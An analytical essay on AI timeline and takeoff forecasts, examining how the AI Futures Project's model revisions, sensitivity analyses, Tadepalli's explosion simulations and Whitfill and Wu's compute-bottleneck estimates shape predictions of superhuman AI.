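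The claim is harder to assess for the forecasters' own views. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's history mostly fits the claim. He moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, citing corrections to the model and "downlift" (presumably METR's finding that AI tools had slowed some experienced programmers). He moved it to 2035 that November after seeing early results from the new model.

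Kokotajlo's revisions fit less well. His median went from 2028 in April 2025 to 2030 in November in response to events, which he wrote seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. An earlier change, from 2027 to 2028, shows how evidence can influence a forecaster through a model. He said an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him, but he suspected it had done so because events such as a slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) had already shaped his intuitions.

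As the AI Futures Project complains, several newspapers confused the comparison further by setting the old forecast's most likely year against the date the new model gives for median inputs. These are different statistics, so the gap between them does not measure a change of view.

### A change missing from the total

The five-year figure compares the new model, whose median case is superexponential, with the old model's superexponential run. The old model's exponential run gave September 2028, only three and a quarter years before the new model's date of December 2031. The AI Futures Project chose the superexponential run as the closer match. That choice is reasonable, but the resulting comparison leaves out a change that brought the forecast forward.

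In April 2025 Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a probability of 45% each. He later raised the probability of superexponential growth to about 90%. Someone starting from the exponential run would therefore first move the date 20 months earlier, by switching to superexponential growth, and then move it later by almost five years.

Lifland raised the probability mainly because he gave more weight to his group's argument from infinite horizons. He told AXRP that he had thought from the start that growth should probably be superexponential, but had split the probability because he knew of little empirical support and other people disagreed. To decide how steep the curve should be, he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, then looked at what curve his answers implied. He also gave a little weight to how well the curve fitted past data. So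 the new model's steeper growth, which partly offsets the delays in the published breakdown, rests largely on judgement.

### What a different order would change

The four parts add up to the whole gap, but the size of each can depend on the order in which the changes are made. For example, the slower compute and staff series can delay a forecast only if it extends into the slow years, and the old forecast did not. The old model already halved compute growth from 2029 and slowed the growth of research staff from about 2028, but it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, before either slowdown.

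Suppose a superhuman coder is six years away at the present pace. Early automation would double the pace, while a shortage of chips and staff would halve it after the fourth year.

| | No shortage | Shortage after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Automation doubles the pace | 3 years | 3 years |
| No automation | 6 years | 8 years |

A modeller who adds the shortage first finds no effect, and attributes the whole five-year delay to removing automation. A modeller who removes automation first attributes three years of the delay to that change and two to the shortage.

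Revisions to the April models in May 2025 show the same pattern. AI 2027 reports that a new schedule for the growth of research staff did not change the time-horizon model's median, originally August 2027, but delayed the benchmark model's median, originally December 2028, by four months. A new compute schedule had no effect on the first model and delayed the second by two months, though the simulations were too noisy for a difference that small to mean much. The seven separate effects on the time-horizon model sum to 21 months, but the actual shift was 18. The group attributes the mismatch to noise, but overlap between the changes may also contribute.

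Some of these revisions also span more than one of the later categories. The largest, which added 13 months to the time-horizon model's median, introduced diminishing returns and combined labour with compute in the same step. In December the group reported these as two separate changes, so one can't simply take the 13 months from May as the share due to diminishing returns in December's breakdown.

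The two years attributed to early automation probably also depend on the order in which the parts are replaced. In the rough calculation above, removing AI's help completely delays the old model's date by about 20 months, and the new model only weakens that help, so the delay should be shorter. Unless rounding explains the difference, the group must have measured this part after other changes had lengthened the forecast. Fixing the bug also has a larger effect on a longer forecast, because the error has more time to matter. The fix adds about five months to the superexponential run and ten to the exponential one.

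Replacing the parts in a different order could change how much of the gap each one explains, but it seems unlikely to overturn the claim that modelling mattered more than evidence in this replacement. The old model's automation roughly halved the time needed for a given amount of progress. If the group measured the 0.6-year delay from slower horizons while that automation was still in place, the delay would be about 1.2 years without it, and longer still if compute growth had slowed by then. But the 0.6-year delay would have to quadruple to account for half the gap.

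### The April 2026 revision

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the new model's inputs but kept its equations. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder earlier by roughly a year and a half, and their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by about as much.

The measured part came from METR, which had released a revised version of its time-horizon tests. The group switched to the new version and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. These results suggested that the fast growth seen since 2024 was continuing, so both forecasters shortened their doubling times. This part still involved some judgement, because they had to decide how much weight to give recent growth.

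Kokotajlo's other change was to shorten the time horizon he required of an automated coder, which was a judgement. On an exponential trend, this would make his forecast six to nine months earlier. The effect should be smaller on the superexponential curve he prefers, because the last doublings are the quickest. The faster trend therefore probably accounts for at least half of his shift of roughly a year and a half.

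Lifland's forecast provides a check on this estimate. His date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update lists no change to his required horizon. New measurements and a shorter doubling time can evidently produce a shift this large without a shorter required horizon.

Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, once as a point on METR's trend and again as his reason for lowering the requirement. These can be separate evidence, because the score measures how long a task the system can complete, while the requirement depends on how useful a system with that score is in practice. But if he lowered the requirement because of the high score itself, he counted the same evidence twice.

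In the December replacement, measured horizons delayed the date by 0.6 years. A few months later, new measurements brought it forward by perhaps twice as much. Modelling may have outweighed evidence in the move from one model to the other, but it did not do so in every revision by the same group.

### Why the takeoff forecast slowed down

The December replacement also slowed the predicted takeoff. The old takeoff model followed milestones from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step, the group estimated how long human researchers would need on their own and how much AI would speed them up. The model assumed a fixed supply of compute.

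The pace depended on r, the strength of returns to software research. The group had no direct estimate of r, so it guessed how long humans would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher and calculated r from that. It used 2.77 in one part of the model and 1.56 in another. Each doubling of AI's research speed-up took b = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 0.64 times for the first value of r and 0.78 times for the second.

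The new model calculates the ratio from research taste. Let h be the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves, and m the rate at which better taste makes research more productive as effective compute grows. If only taste improves,

b = 2^(h/m − 1)

With the new median values, h is 0.315 and m is 0.248, which makes b about 1.2. Ten doublings take about 3.2 times as long as the first when b is 0.7, and 26 times as long when b is 1.2.

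Most of the change comes from m, which combines the gap between top and median researchers with the speed at which AI's taste improves. The old model estimated that gap explicitly, and the AI Futures Project considers its new value for h fairly favourable to a fast takeoff. It therefore concludes that its old r must have implied much faster improvement in taste. With h at 0.315, m would have to be about 2.6 times its new value to restore a ratio of 0.7.

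But a 27% rise in m would be enough to stop the doublings from getting longer, and the group's forecasters disagree by more than that. In August 2026, Lifland raised his median estimate of how fast taste improves, in the model's units, from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo's was already 3. With everything else in the calculation unchanged, replacing 2.1 with 3 would make each doubling shorter than the last.

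This change in the takeoff forecast is difficult to classify as structural or evidential. The new estimate of taste uses data about AI's progress in other abilities. The old equations had no separate quantity for taste improvement, so such data could affect the forecast only by changing someone's guess about the length of a stage. The new structure can use these data directly, but it also adds a hard-to-check assumption that taste will improve about as quickly as those other abilities did.

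The ratio is also not directly comparable between the two models, because the new one lets compute grow during takeoff and includes further gains from automated coding. Only 17% of the new model's simulations have a ratio below 0.7, but it gives a 38% chance of reaching superintelligence as quickly as the old model's median. Comparing only the ratios therefore makes the forecasts look further apart than they are.

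### Waiting for the next training run

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a retraining delay, which slowed takeoff again. Before that, a discovery that made training more efficient immediately raised the simulated AI's abilities.

Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes a year and b is 0.7. Ten doublings take about 39 months, and even an unlimited number would take only 40. If every doubling also requires three months of retraining, the first ten take 69 months, and there is no longer any date by which an unlimited number could happen. With b at 1.2, ten doublings already take 26 years, so the extra 30 months hardly matter. The delay mainly limits the fastest takeoffs. (The actual model simulates the training run instead of adding a fixed delay to each doubling.)

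The group reports a somewhat slower takeoff with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs. This change is structural and required no new data, since everyone involved already knew that training takes time. Kokotajlo had written in December that he wanted to think more about research steps that must happen in sequence. Brendan Halstead suspects that the model still omits some of these steps. In his own forecast, each simulated takeoff has a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum.

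## Which inputs and assumptions move the forecast

Replacing a model's parts one by one helps explain why two forecasts differ. For a single model, sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the spread of its forecasts. The results suggest which measurement would narrow that spread most.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to set every input to its best guess, then vary one at a time between its lowest and highest plausible values, resetting it before moving to the next, and record how far the forecast moves. METR's finding that one parameter can shift the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049 is a result of this kind. Such results are easy to interpret because only one input has changed. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) adds that modellers also use this method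 because they tend to trust their central values and because programs crash more often when many inputs change at once.

They object that changing one input at a time covers very little of what the model can do. If three inputs are the dimensions of a cube with the best guesses at its centre, this method can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every test lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced a geometric proof of this kind. The ball fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. Its share keeps shrinking as inputs are added, and the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters.

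Testing combinations of extreme values matters when inputs interact. Suppose AI can reach some milestone by 2035 only if the electricity supply grows quickly and algorithms also improve quickly. If the modeller's central case is slow for both, speeding up either one alone changes nothing. Varying one input at a time would therefore make both look unimportant, although speeding up both would make the milestone possible.

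### Dividing up the variance

Global methods avoid this problem by varying all the inputs together. The modeller draws a value for each input from its range, runs the model, repeats this thousands of times, and then divides the variance of the results among the inputs. For a forecast Y and an input X,

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average forecast when X is known and the other inputs still vary. The index is the share of the variance that the modeller can expect to remove by learning X alone. The other common measure is

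total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

This is the share that would remain, on average, if the modeller learned the value of every input except X. It includes effects that X has only in combination with other inputs. If the inputs are independent and their effects simply add up, the two indices are equal.

In the electricity example, the milestone has a one in four chance, so its variance is ¼ × ¾, or 3/16. Learning about electricity changes the chance to either ½ or 0, which have a variance of 1/16. The first-order index for electricity is therefore one third, and the index for algorithms is the same. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two, which the one-at-a-time test could not detect. Each total index includes this interaction, so each is two thirds.

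These indices depend on the input ranges as well as the equations. An input fixed at a single value gets an index of zero, even if varying it would change the forecast a lot. Saltelli and colleagues also warn that honest ranges can produce an inconveniently wide forecast, which may tempt modellers to adjust the ranges until the result looks better.

### Tadepalli's simulations

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used a global analysis to examine whether a software intelligence explosion will occur. In his model, it occurs only if AI becomes more efficient quickly enough and takes over new research tasks quickly enough. He drew values for the model's six inputs 200,000 times and got an explosion in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency improved too slowly in 37%, only the takeover of tasks was too slow in 7%, and both were too slow in the remaining 7%.

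He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, so he says the 49% should not be read as the probability of an explosion. He has more trust in the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because it was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws. The table gives his first-order indices, with growth rates in natural logarithms per year.

| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty removed by learning it |
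|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research input | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths (tail index) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | About 0 |
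| All inputs except efficiency, learned together | | | 24% |

Knowing efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs. For example, fast efficiency growth is not enough for an explosion if AI takes over new tasks too slowly. The total index for efficiency, which includes both its own effect and these interactions, is 76%.

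Knowing the exact rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance but still leave a lot of doubt. On average, the remaining uncertainty would be about the same as that of a forecaster who gives an explosion a 16% or 84% chance. How much someone learned from the rate would depend on its value, since an explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

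The growth of the time horizon has almost no effect in Tadepalli's model, although the AI Futures Project bases much of its timelines forecast on it. Tadepalli uses the horizon to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks, and his condition on that speed already holds in 85% of draws. He also gives the horizon's growth a fairly narrow range. The AI Futures Project uses the trend to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, so the two results don't conflict. But the two models imply different choices about which measurement to fund.

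### What the efficiency estimates measure

Tadepalli took his central rate of efficiency growth from four published estimates, which differ by more than a factor of ten.

| What the estimate covers | Rate per year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
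| Compute needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |

This looks like an evidential disagreement, since all four numbers are candidate values for the same parameter. Better data could help. The estimate for running AI is closest to what the model needs, but it rests on the prices of a small set of open models over about a year and a half.

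But the lowest estimate is low mainly because it excludes improvements whose benefits grow with scale, which made up most of the historical gain. Whether software could keep improving in this way while hardware stayed fixed depends on how AI research works. More measurements of the overall rate would not answer that question, so part of this disagreement is structural.

The simulations also leave out most of the disagreement between the sources. Tadepalli averaged the four rates and gave the result a spread equal to the average of the sources' own uncertainties. The lowest estimate is almost six standard deviations below the centre, so the simulations almost never draw it. If that estimate were correct, his model would not produce an explosion with any of the other inputs he considers.

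This may not distort the 49% much. By a rough calculation, drawing from one source at a time in proportion to its weight would make efficiency growth fast enough in about 57% of cases, compared with 56% in his simulations. The low estimate reduces the figure, but the estimate for running AI is above the average and raises it again. The main problem is that readers can't see that a sixth of the weight is on an estimate that rules out an explosion.

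Another of his ranges includes a structural choice about whether to count experiment compute as a research input. His central value for growth in research input, 0.86, is the growth of staff at AI companies, while the upper value, 1.15, also counts experiment compute. An explosion requires efficiency to grow faster than research input. The ratio of efficiency growth to research input growth is 1.07 at the central values, but 0.8 with the higher figure for research input. Part of the 11% in the table therefore reflects a dispute about whether to include experiment compute.

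Tadepalli drew the inputs independently because they came from unrelated data sources, but the quantities may still be related. If algorithms are improving faster than he assumes, efficiency growth and software's share of time-horizon growth would probably both be higher, and the indices could change.

He acknowledges that his equations leave out experiment compute and that some research tasks always remain for humans in his model. He also acknowledges that if AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat this only as greater efficiency. The 45% is therefore the value of a measurement to someone who already accepts his model.

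### Uncertainty about which model is right

The same mathematics can include several models. Let M be the model, and give each one a weight for how likely it is to be right. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The first term is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between their mean forecasts. The second term measures structural disagreement only if every model runs on the same evidence. If each modeller uses their own inputs, it also includes their disagreements about the inputs.

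Suppose two models have equal weights. One has a mean date of 2030 and a standard deviation of four years, and the other has a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of eight. The average variance within the models is (16 + 64)/2, or 40. Their means are each five years from the combined mean of 2035, so the variance between them is 25. Model structure therefore accounts for 25 of the 65 units of total variance, or 38%, which would remain even if the inputs were known perfectly.

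This can greatly change the value of a measurement. Someone might give Tadepalli's model a 50% chance of being right and otherwise believe that a shortage of experiment compute makes an explosion impossible. Their overall probability of an explosion would be about 25%. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove about 15% of their uncertainty, compared with 45% for someone certain of the model. Learning which model is right would remove about a third, so the most useful research for them would be on whether experiments hold AI progress back.

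All of these shares depend on how the models are weighted. If the model centred on 2030 gets 90% of the weight, structure accounts for 30% of the variance. If the later model gets 90%, the share falls to 13%, because that model has a much wider spread. Weighting every published model equally doesn't avoid the choice. If someone publishes a near-copy of the later model, the two together get two thirds of the weight, and the structural share drops from 38% to 32% even though the copy adds no new evidence. This is a practical problem because several AI forecasting models were developed from the same earlier models.

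### Runs in which the event never happens

Calculating a variance requires a number for every run, but some runs never reach the event. When Hadshar ran the Direct Approach on superforecasters' inputs, about a third of the probability lay beyond 2100 or on the event never happening. A modeller can't calculate a mean date without deciding how to treat these runs.

Suppose the event in the example above never happens in 10% of the later model's runs. If the modeller drops these runs, structure still accounts for 38% of the variance. That share falls to 24% if the modeller records them as 2100, and to 12% if the modeller records them as 2200. The arbitrary date used for "never" can therefore affect the share more than anything in the models does.

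It is safer to ask whether the event happens by a given date, because that question has an answer for every run. Tadepalli's analysis has this advantage, since each draw either leads to an explosion or doesn't. The share of uncertainty that comes from structure depends on the date chosen. If both models' dates are normally distributed, excluding runs in which the event never happens, structure accounts for 44% of the uncertainty about whether the event happens by 2035. For 2050 the share is only 11%, because the event is likely by then in both models.

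Climate scientists are used to this. In 2009 Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton divided the uncertainty in climate projections into natural variability, differences between climate models, and differences between emissions scenarios. For global temperature, natural variability and model differences dominate over the next decade or two, and the choice of scenario matters little. By the end of the century, the choice of scenario is the largest source of uncertainty.

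AI forecasters could do something similar by treating compute growth as the scenario. They would first need a set of models that different groups run on the same scenarios to predict the same quantity. Climate scientists already have such a set, as did the oil forecasters whose results Draper analyzed.

### When an input hardly matters

Sensitivity analysis can also show that an input has surprisingly little influence. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. One complaint concerned the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5/0.1). Neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs affects that limit.

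The table shows the consequences, using Lifland's requirement of 20,000 hours. The figures are calculated from his median inputs and leave out the speed-up from AI research assistance, which would roughly halve them.

| Starting time horizon | Wait with exponential growth | Wait with superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 55 months | 33 months |
| 15 minutes (actual value) | 73 months | 37 months |
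| 15 milliseconds | 145 months | 43 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Shortening the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, adds only eight months to the superexponential wait. Changing the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters far more. Starting from 15 minutes, the wait is 51 months if each doubling takes 5% less time and 28 months if it takes 15% less.

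A Reddit user ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond horizon. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still around the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Peter Johnson, another critic, tried several other starting values and concluded that the length of tasks AI could currently do had almost no effect on the forecast.

Lifland pointed out that the most likely date stayed in place but the median did not. Johnson's medians ranged from 2027 to 2035. Only about 45% of the simulation's runs used the superexponential curve, and those runs kept the early peak in place. Most of the others used the exponential curve, and their dates moved much later.

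Lifland also thought it reasonable for the peak to stay early, because he expected growth in compute and research staff to slow around 2029. But he accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when it gave a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year, starting from AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon. His settings for the curve were in effect chosen for AI's 2025 horizon, and he said he would have thought steep superexponential growth much less likely if AI had started from a much shorter one.

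This is a fair defence of the published forecast, since nobody believed the horizon was 15 nanoseconds. It also shows a limit of the test, which changed one input while holding fixed others that should have changed with it. But the superexponential forecast also responds weakly to realistic changes in the horizon. If AI's horizon had turned out to be four hours instead of 15 minutes, the exponential forecast would have moved 18 months earlier and the superexponential one only about four months. A surprisingly good result on METR's tests would hardly have changed the superexponential forecast unless the forecasters also revised the curve.

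A forecast can have low sensitivity to an input for a good reason. In Tadepalli's model, for example, the growth of the time horizon hardly matters because a different condition usually determines the outcome. In the *AI 2027* model, the starting horizon hardly matters because the chosen curve reaches infinity on a fixed schedule, so whether the low sensitivity is reasonable depends on the evidence for that curve.

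### The argument over the curve

titotal thought there was almost none. Near the end of the curve, AI would go from tasks that take a person 1,000 years to tasks that take 10,000 years in about five weeks. titotal asked what could cause such a jump, given that five weeks bring little new compute, data or staff, and that the model counts the help from AI researchers separately.

In their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that their thinking on this had been underdeveloped when they published. They still defended superexponential growth, arguing in part that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. An AI with these skills can apply them repeatedly, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

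This gives a plausible reason for doublings to get easier, but it doesn't explain why each should take 10% less time than the last. Lifland conceded that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary. That choice also had a large effect on the forecast, which the published uncertainty did not reflect because the original model fixed the shrinkage at 10% in every superexponential run. Because it was fixed, a global sensitivity analysis of that model would have given the shrinkage an index of zero.

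titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025. It implied that AI had been multiplying the speed of research by about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic, whose inputs titotal was using, believed that the tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The response blames this mostly on the programming error that titotal found, and says that the corrected model fits the past much better. It also admits that the good fit of the superexponential curve was luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. Saltelli and colleagues write that global sensitivity analyses nearly always uncover errors in a model, so a wider set of tests might have caught this one earlier.

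### Assumptions or parameter ranges?

Johnson argued that the two sources of superexponential growth, the curve and the speed-up from AI research, completely determined the main result. He thought the forecasters should have presented them first and published tests of how much they affected it. Another commenter said that testing basic assumptions, such as whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, had become more useful than refining parameter ranges, because the assumptions already determined the conclusion.

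Lifland replied that his group's model did not assume an explosion. Many of its simulations did not produce one, and its 90th percentile for the arrival of superintelligence was later than 2100. Sceptics could enter their own values and get an explosion in fewer than half of the runs.

Johnson's claim seems too strong, even for the superexponential runs. In those runs, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. The forecasters' 80% range for that doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, so the limit could fall anywhere from 25 to 90 months after the start. The date therefore depends heavily on the first doubling time, which METR can measure, though it hardly depends on the current horizon.

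Lifland is right that his model allowed for a future without an explosion, but not every sceptic could express their reasons in it. The original model had no parameter for AI researchers running short of compute for experiments. A sceptic who expected this could lower r, the strength of returns to software research, until explosions became rare. But every new measurement of r would then change their forecast, even though their disagreement was about compute. Lifland had some sympathy with this kind of objection, and said he felt much the same about GATE.

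## When the same data support opposite answers

If AI takes over AI research while the supply of compute stays fixed, whether progress speeds up or stalls depends on how well extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure this using data on staffing and compute at four AI companies. The same data gave opposite answers under two different assumptions about how research uses compute.

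### When scarce compute stops an explosion

Whitfill and Wu use the same growth law for software efficiency S as GATE, but they split research effort R into compute and labour:

R = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for research, L is cognitive labour, and α is the weight on compute. As in Davidson's model, the elasticity of substitution σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α). In the growth law, φ still describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. (Whitfill and Wu use other letters for some of these, and their φ is 1 minus this one.)

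Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, L grows with S even on fixed hardware. Growth in S then becomes explosive under these conditions:

- σ below 1: φ < 0
- σ equal to 1: φ < (1 − α) × λ
- σ above 1: φ < λ

When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and the condition is the usual one, that r = λ/φ exceeds 1. At σ = 1, more labour still produces more research, but r must exceed 1/(1 − α). If α, the weight on compute, is two thirds, r must exceed 3.

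When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers the company runs. An explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

### Two equations for the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. It then buys compute until another dollar of compute adds as much to research as another dollar of wages. With H employees, a wage of w and a compute price of p, this means

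[α/(1 − α)] × (H/K)^(1/σ) = p/w

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an equation that they can fit to data:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

So σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when compute gets 1% cheaper relative to staff. Only human labour appears here, because they assume AI did no research before 2025.

Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The reasoning is that a company training bigger models needs bigger experiments to find out what works. If T is training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is

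N = x × K/T

Here x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run a thousandth the size of the full one is informative enough, x is 1,000. The same cost calculation now gives

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Each observation is one company in one year. The main estimates use 27 observations, although the listed years add up to only 25. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI's database, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They took wages from company accounts where these existed and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites.

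The table gives their estimates of σ, including several checks on the main result.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 | 27 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 | 16 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 | 23 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 | 11 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 | 27 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 | 27 |

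An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

Whitfill and Wu also calculated standard errors that allow for guesswork in the data. These imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. Neither range includes 1, so someone who saw only one result would conclude that the data were enough to tell whether compute is a bottleneck.

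### Why one term reverses the answer

Economists infer substitution from how spending responds to prices. If buyers spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper, they are using it to replace other things. If its share rises as it gets more expensive, they evidently can't replace it with something else.

AI companies' spending on compute has risen relative to wages. Arithmetic operations have become cheaper, so the rise looks like companies substituting compute for labor. But the largest training runs have grown much faster than the price of an operation has fallen, so an experiment of nearly that size has become more expensive. Measured by the price of such experiments, the same rise looks like companies depending on compute that labor can't easily replace.

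Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, a company's training runs and research compute both grow tenfold, and its headcount triples. Compute per employee has risen 3.3-fold in response to a halving of its price, so σ is ln 3.3/ln 2, or about 1.7. The same figures give a different answer if research compute is measured in near-frontier experiments. The company can run as many of these as before, but each costs five times as much and there are a third as many per employee, so σ is ln 3/ln 5, or about 0.7.

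### Which equation is more believable

Whitfill and Wu note that if the first equation is correct, adding training compute to it should not change the estimate of σ. The estimate changed a great deal, which counts in favour of near-frontier experiments. The second equation also explains more of the variation, 98% compared with 86% for the first.

Both comparisons depend on research compute, the least reliable number in the data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of it for most companies and years. *The Information* reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments, x × K/T, constant. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

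The assumption also changes what the second regression measures. With K set to T/3, the left side is ln T − ln H minus a constant, and ln T is also on the right side. After controlling for training compute, only headcount can make the left side vary with prices. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that companies with equally large training runs had about the same number of employees whether compute was cheap or expensive. It provides no separate information about how many experiments they ran.

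If the true ratio of research to training compute varied, adding training compute could change the estimate of σ even if the raw-compute equation were correct, and part of the better fit could be an artefact. To raise the second estimate from −0.10 to 1, the ratio would have to slightly more than double each time the price of compute halved relative to wages, among companies with training runs of the same size. That is a large change but hard to rule out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. This makes the ratio 9 instead of one third, although the division between research and training may differ between the two sources. A constant ratio of 9 would leave both estimates of σ unchanged, because it would only alter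 the constant term. Only changes in the ratio over time would affect the estimates, and neither source measures those.

The raw-compute estimate is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but σ falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. A value below 1 would make compute a bottleneck, but the standard error is 0.10, so σ could easily be 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1.

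Other weaknesses affect both equations. PitchBook's headcounts include sales and operations staff, which is harmless only if researchers have remained a constant share of employees. The method also assumes that companies could buy as much compute as they wanted at the going price, which is doubtful in years when chips were scarce. It counts all employees equally, so the estimates can't show whether better researchers need fewer experiments. It would be reasonable to treat the near-frontier result as a modest reason to expect a bottleneck, because bigger models probably need bigger experiments, but to give little weight to the precise value of −0.10.

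### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

Before these estimates existed, the argument relied on data from other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson quotes Epoch AI's version of the objection. Epoch cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014. Epoch argued that with a similar elasticity, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

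Davidson converts such elasticities into a maximum speed. As with partial automation in his Full Takeoff Model, unlimited labour can raise research effort at most by a factor of

α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights on labour and compute, the manufacturing estimate (ρ of about −0.4) would allow AI software to improve at most six times as fast as today. The economic estimates of ρ that Davidson knows of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum somewhere between two and a hundred times today's pace.

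Davidson gives several reasons why AI research should face a weaker bottleneck. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by several powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers by Lifland and Kokotajlo, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Companies can also substitute between labour and capital more easily once they have had time to reorganise, and Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. There may also be several ways to improve AI, and a company could choose whichever needs the least compute.

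Davidson concludes from these considerations, and from what AI researchers told him they could do with abundant labour, that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible and that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. His argument about extrapolation applies to this range too, since nobody has observed research with a thousand times more labour per unit of compute. He estimated ρ by judging which maximum speed-ups seemed believable, so his estimate can't serve as independent evidence for those speed-ups.

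The maximum is also very sensitive to the weight on compute, which Davidson set at one half. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a weight of about two thirds on compute. With ρ at −0.2, that weight lowers the maximum from 32-fold to about eightfold, below the level Davidson considers plausible.

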